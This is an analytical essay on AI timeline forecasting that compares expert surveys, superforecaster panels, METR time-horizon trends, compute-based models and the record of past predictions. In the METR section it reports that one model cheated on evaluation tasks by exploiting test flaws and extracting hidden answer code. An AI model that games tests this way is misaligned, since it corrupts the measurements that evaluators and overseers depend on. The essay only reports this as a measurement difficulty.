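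Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that may have contributed to the gap. First, respondents are told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question. Ruling out wars and economic collapse should make the forecasts earlier, though hardly by half a century. Second, respondents reach the question about full automation after answering questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after being asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

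The second difference looks more important. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably base their date for full automation on that job, while people who read "every task" without such a prompt may think of ordinary intellectual work and forget the hardest cases, which the definition includes. If so, the HLMI date is too early for what the question literally asks, and may be closer to a forecast of when machines will match people at most tasks.

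A third estimate from the 2023 survey fits this reading. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation, but it concerns single areas of AI and leaves out the hardest remaining jobs.

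### How the averaging changes the date

To combine the answers, AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve comes from a standard family, the gamma distribution, and gives that person's probability for every year. It then takes the average of all the curves in each year:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the event happens by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. This does not mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by then, or that a typical researcher thinks the odds are even. If one person gives HLMI by 2047 a 95% chance and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%, although neither of them thinks the odds are even.

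Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Some were terrible, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and usually cannot pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

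The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose three people give a milestone chances of 1%, 5% and 90% by some year. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. In the survey, a minority of respondents give high probabilities even for early dates, which raises the mean, and another minority give low probabilities even for very late dates, which lowers it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either group's answers are, so the median probability starts rising later, rises faster, and gives a narrower range of dates.

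| Question and method, 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows come from Adamczewski's rerun of the published method. The rerun gives 2110 for full automation instead of the paper's 2116. The year 2843 shows how much a group of confident doubters can raise a mean.

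Other methods have their own problems. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, whereas the median was 70. Some statisticians recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more weight. For two forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric result drops to 1.0%. The geometric method doesn't work for this survey because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the whole group's result.

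Adamczewski prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He is more confident about merging the two questions, because he thinks they describe the same event and that people otherwise pick the date they like. He found seven academic articles that quoted either date. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both.

He is right about the selective quoting. But the merged date of 2073 is a compromise between two answers that cannot both be correct, and readers who see only that date would not learn that the answers conflict. Quoting both dates together would address the selective quoting and show the conflict.

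The raw answers from the first round show the same sensitivity. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent who named a year gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 100 years, by 2116. The combined curve reached 50% in 2136.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys many of the same people repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts recruits a new sample each time. LEAP's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments.

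In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses the definition mentioned earlier, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The system must also be on sale, and must reach this level in every mainly non-physical occupation. (A footnote to the same post describes the event differently, as beating "the top human performance" on most such work, which is a higher bar.)

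Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, and a year of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To include it, multiply:

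P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

For experts, this gives 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050, and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

This date is about 15 years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts reports for HLMI, even though LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier to reach. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, leaves out a tenth of the tasks, and allows the system to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's panelists had also seen well over a year of further progress. Some of the difference may arise because LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority recognise it, and some may come from LEAP's use of medians. The two groups may also simply disagree.

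The panelists' views have changed less than those of the survey respondents. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked panelists to rate on a ten-point scale how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, and it repeated the question in the eighth wave. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the same people answered both times, a change of sample can't explain the rise, a possibility that AI Impacts can rule out only indirectly in its survey.

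### Forecasting what other panelists will say

Asking about the panel's future opinion lets LEAP settle a question by polling the panel, but it has also caused confusion. In an early question, LEAP asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress.

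Those are different quantities. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording after objections from readers, including a critic who writes as titotal. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

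The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a probability. But the event they are forecasting is still a vote, which could come years after the system it concerns. Jensen Huang already says that AGI has arrived, and many researchers looking at the same models disagree. A panelist who expects this disagreement to continue should give a later date for majority agreement than for AGI itself.

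Looser definitions of AGI produce much earlier dates. In the Cybernews poll, where AGI only had to match a well-trained person, 19.4% of respondents expected it in three to five years, Playtech reports. Adding those who thought it already existed or was at most two years away brings the total to 66%. Yet 52.4% of respondents also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold both views. The poll is small, but it suggests that people who think a breakthrough is necessary don't always think AGI is far away. For superintelligence, the share who think a breakthrough is necessary rises to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

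### How much individual researchers disagree

In AI Impacts' charts, the narrow band around the combined curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much respondents agreed. Grace and colleagues explain that the band narrowed in 2023 because more people answered, not because their forecasts had converged.

Adamczewski shows that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. With the two questions merged, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation anywhere from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. On the question about occupations alone, answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average that falls between the two clusters represents very few people.

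Part of this spread comes from the wording, and Adamczewski allows that one could call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. But people who received the same question also disagreed widely. In 2023, among those asked to name the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, the middle 70% of answers ran from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years away. These researchers publish in the same places and can read the same results, so their shared knowledge is not enough to settle even the decade. Some may have much better judgement than others, but the survey cannot show which ones. A government that planned only for the average date would ignore the at least 15% of respondents who expected even odds within seven years, and at least as many who thought it would take fifty years or more.

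## Extrapolating from trends and models

Forecasters who distrust opinion can start from measurements. They pick a quantity that has risen steadily and calculate when, at its current pace, it will reach a level that they think corresponds to human ability. The calculation is easy, but the pace may change, and people can disagree about which level matters.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters now use most comes from METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled human would need. It indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less, or how long the model can work unattended.

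Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a script, takes a person three seconds, and one of the longest, making a financial program run faster, takes a programmer eight hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, for 2,529 hours in total, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Models then attempted every task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or failure.

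For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, its chance of success is 80% on a 12-minute task and 20% on a five-hour one. These numbers are realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from it. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed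 results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks. The doubling time was 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The periods overlap, and the estimate for models since 2024 relies on the fewest models.

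Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, so its January figures for individual models are slightly out of date.

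METR's bigger problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". When a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

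Cheating is another difficulty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

### From a horizon to a date

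If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until a model reaches a longer horizon is

days = doubling time × log₂(target / current).

Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The rough figure for Mythos Preview is 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there would take a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, and reaching a work year of 2,000 hours would take 7 doublings. METR's interval for the model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the table repeats the calculation from both ends of that interval.

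| Current horizon | Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Work month | 300 days | 443 days | 665 days |
| 16 hours | Work year | 617 days | 911 days | 1,369 days |
| 8.5 hours | Work month | 381 days | 562 days | 844 days |
| 8.5 hours | Work year | 698 days | 1,030 days | 1,548 days |
| 55 hours | Work month | 142 days | 210 days | 315 days |
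| 55 hours | Work year | 459 days | 678 days | 1,019 days |

If the time horizon was 16 hours at the start of April 2026, shortly after METR tested the model, it would reach a month in January 2027, June 2027 or January 2028, depending on the doubling time. It would reach a year in December 2027, September 2028 or December 2029. With the other starting points, the month-long horizon could come as early as August 2026, which has already passed, or as late as July 2028.

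Uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as uncertainty about the pace for the month target. At a doubling time of 131 days, lowering the start from 55 hours to 8.5 delays either target by 352 days. With a 16-hour start, raising the doubling time from 89 to 197 days delays the month target by 365 days and the year target by 752. Better long tasks for measuring the starting point would therefore help a lot with forecasts for 2027, but much less with forecasts for 2030.

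The original 2025 extrapolation gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for the month-long horizon, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The paper's introduction gives mid-2031, but mid-2030 fits the stated width of about two years.) Kwa and colleagues warned that this interval excluded most of their uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. They also estimated an even chance of a month-long horizon by some time in 2027 if the faster pace of 2024–2025 continued.

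A forecaster who knew about both trends could still choose badly between them. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and the author raised this to a median of 24 to allow for the faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with most of the year left.

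### Why a month-long horizon may not be enough

Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. New employees start to be useful after about a month, and the researcher Richard Ngo had defined "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. But METR's horizon covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity rather than tasks in general, so a model could reach 167 hours on METR's tasks without meeting Ngo's definition.

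Time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and ordinary computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A program that can complete a month-long coding task might therefore still fail at an hour-long task in another field.

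The people whose completion times METR used to measure task length were new to each task. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer work, a 167-hour task would take an experienced insider between 9 and 33 hours. METR's estimates also use a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers.

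METR's tasks have clear goals that software can check, unlike much of what people do at work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

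In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths that forecasters infer from benchmarks for the same success rate are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

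A constant gap between benchmark and real-world horizons would only delay the predicted dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 447 days at the fastest of METR's three rates and 991 days at the slowest. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continued, it would undermine the extrapolation itself, but the evidence covers only four months at one company.

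Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that AI with even a 50% success rate on month-long tasks would transform society. But a system could have that effect while falling well short of HLMI.

### Biological anchors

Before forecasters had data on AI models doing long tasks, the best-known forecasting model used the human brain as its reference point. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now at METR, circulated it in 2020 as a draft report on AI timelines. She asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

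Cotra used biology to make several estimates of the computation needed for training, which she called anchors. The lowest treats training as similar to a childhood. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. The highest, about 10⁴¹ calculations, is a rough total for all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution. Between these are estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain, which vary with how long the network must work before learning whether it has succeeded. Another anchor uses the amount of information in the human genome.

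She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution for the compute required. She then estimated how much compute a developer could afford in each year:

affordable compute = spending × calculations per dollar × gains from better algorithms

In her central forecast, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, algorithms would improve at a similar rate, and spending on the largest training runs would grow. She then calculated the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the probability that a developer could afford the compute needed to train it. Her median was around 2050.

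Cotra's median depended largely on how she weighted the anchors, which was a matter of her own judgement. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms each doubled affordable compute every two and a half years, together they would increase it tenfold about every four years. The highest anchor is 17 factors of ten above the lowest, so with constant spending, developers would reach it about 70 years later.

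Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much a program needs from how much a brain uses. The amount needed depends on which algorithm people discover, and nobody can work that out from biology. As a precedent, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that machines would match it around 2010.

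Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a more precise claim than Cotra had made. Her distribution covered many decades and included some probability that none of the anchors was enough. Karnofsky valued the report mainly as a reason to think that transformative AI was likely this century, and a rough upper estimate can support that conclusion even if AI works nothing like a brain.

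Yudkowsky seems right that the anchors could not narrow the date to a particular decade. Outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the childhood anchor, yet GPT-4 was nowhere near matching humans across all tasks. This doesn't refute Cotra, who had given that anchor little weight. But between 2020 and 2022 she moved her median by roughly ten years, to about 2040, so the framework constrained her answer only loosely. Karnofsky's more modest defence is stronger, since it requires only that enough compute would eventually make up for poor algorithms.

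### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, combines compute with METR's time horizons to forecast when AI will become an automated coder. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

The model forecasts "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If a new method gets the same result with half the calculation, effective compute doubles. The forecast uses the growth of hardware and research staff, and allows for AI speeding up research. The modellers then decide what time horizon an automated coder would need and use METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that requires.

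The group's predictions have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding, in the *AI 2027* scenario | Early 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than before |
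| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all authors | Probably during 2027 |

The first row is less comparable than it looks, because *AI 2027* described one possible scenario in detail, not a median forecast. Still, the model that replaced the group's original in December 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also estimated, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

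Four months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, for reasons including METR's new estimates and the results of recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

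A simple calculation shows how much those two judgements matter. If the 80% horizon starts at four hours, roughly the figure for Mythos Preview, and doubles every 5.5 months, it reaches three work years in 58 months. Doubling every 4 months shortens that to 42 months, and lowering the target to one work year shortens it further to 36. The project's own model is more complex, but part of its revision came from changing the target, not from new measurements.

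The blogger titotal had attacked the original model in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of that model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, then the total for infinitely many doublings is

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d.

With a first doubling of six months, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, whether the model starts from one minute or one day. Today's measured horizon therefore has little effect on the final date. According to titotal, the authors had given little justification for this curve, and it matched past data poorly. In the same critique, titotal found that a chart the authors had circulated did not show the curve their model used.

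Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the original forecast, replied that several of the criticisms were correct, including the one about the chart, and the authors made changes. He still defended accelerating growth. He argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

Lifland's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. METR's data didn't support the argument in 2025. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

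Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have since conceded much of this. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. In August they added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They call this speed-up uplift and extrapolate the doubling of uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast, uplift minus 1 is 0.5, and four doublings raise it to 8, a ninefold speed-up. Uplift is closer to the event they want to predict, but they still have to decide how much uplift an automated coder would provide. They also experimented with extrapolating AI companies' revenue.

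The November forecast uses a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly a system for which a company would give up all its human researchers, even if the alternative were a team of the world's best without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

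Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI itself. METR's estimate is relevant evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the conclusion.

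### A trend that changed in 2024

All these methods can give wrong forecasts if the pace of progress changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how large the resulting error can be. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, which allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark results in common.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Extending the earlier rate from there gives about 154 for September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The old trend would not have reached that score until 2028.

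Thirteen points is a large error. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a forecaster using it to convert the prediction would have expected a horizon about six times too short. More data from before 2024 would not have helped much, because the error range around a fitted line measures only how far points usually fall from that line, not whether its slope is about to change.

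A second change may have begun in October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's score on this kind of index was rising about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's assessment included three internal models that 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as better than any the public has seen.

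Public models show no such doubling. The best public score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. Naam notes that Anthropic spent part of this period catching up with its competitors, which would make its scores rise faster than the industry's. But companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so public scores could be slow to show a real acceleration. Extending the public trend gives a later date than relying on METR's reading of Anthropic's data, and the published evidence isn't enough to choose between them.

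## How past forecasts turned out

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. The field's founders expected too much too soon. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, and some of those forecasters were cautious because they remembered the founders' mistakes.

### The founders' optimism

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The organisers wanted ten men to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time.

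The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI were wrong by decades, but Armstrong and colleagues argue that the workshop plan would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed an early mass-produced IBM computer. They had often turned hard problems into simple models that worked. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people had managed before, and nobody had strong reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder.

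Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

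Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, checked the sources of such quotations and concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme some of the best-known predictions were. For example, in the passage around his 1960 sentence, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving machines and serving customers face to face, because employers would automate the work at which machines had the greatest relative advantage. This context makes his forecast about employment less extreme, but his claim about what machines would be capable of was still wrong.

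The most extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

The mathematician I. J. Good left a clearer record because he gave dates more than once. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines would transform science in 1978. By 1970 he had postponed his date by sixteen years and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

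Many researchers expected a longer wait than Simon and Minsky did. In the 1973 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50 years (figures are rounded).

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted in 1965 that optimism about AI would fade. He argued that AI research kept producing early successes followed by unexpected difficulties, and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. He was largely right, although he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limits. Armstrong and colleagues note that people in 1965 had good reason to prefer the experts, since Dreyfus had no background in AI, but judging the forecasters by their credentials would have given the wrong answer.

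Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and that many had learned caution from the earlier failures. Even the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this against 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

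Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). One proposed explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career. Another is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this second theory, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

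Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no better than non-experts'. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in their 2014 paper, but it rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how each prediction was made. One label in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on expert intuition alone. It was applied to 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had been counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error.

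Armstrong then reanalysed the data using four groups of people.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, so the claim that experts and non-experts give the same answers no longer has support. The joke has some truth, especially for AGI researchers and futurists, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The finding that predictions disagree widely also still holds, since gaps of fifty years were common however one labels the predictors.

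None of this shows whether experts are more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and all had failed, as they had to, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012. Predictions of AI in 2040 could not yet be judged. The collection was also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser reports that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people interviewed by a single blogger in 2011 and 2012.

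### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores over the next few years. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, their median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the best model reached about 50%, close to what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

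The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. They worked in teams for four months and were rewarded for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Even so, they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to the institute's later scoring, superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and AI experts about 9%, to a machine reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

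The tournament also asked when a single system would pass a long Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. Rose Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the median expert said 2046. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts a month before the launch of ChatGPT. One team said its members who gave later dates were taking "the long view", given about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. Another team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

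The most wide-ranging recent comparison of forecasts with results is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. The table gives his figures.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
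| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

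On both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by more than he did. Todd had expected models to take more than four years to reach a FrontierMath score that they came close to in about 13 months.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and he thinks their predictions were only a little early. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

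This ranking has several problems. Todd chose the questions, and he took part in the debate he is scoring. In March 2025 he published a case for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does count his own misses, including two of his five formal forecasts, both much too low. The measures also overlap, because better models can raise benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue together. Six results in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

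Todd's comparison also makes underestimates easier to find, because he wrote in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast that a score has already passed was certainly too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Similarly, Armstrong and Sotala could find only predictions that had been too early. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

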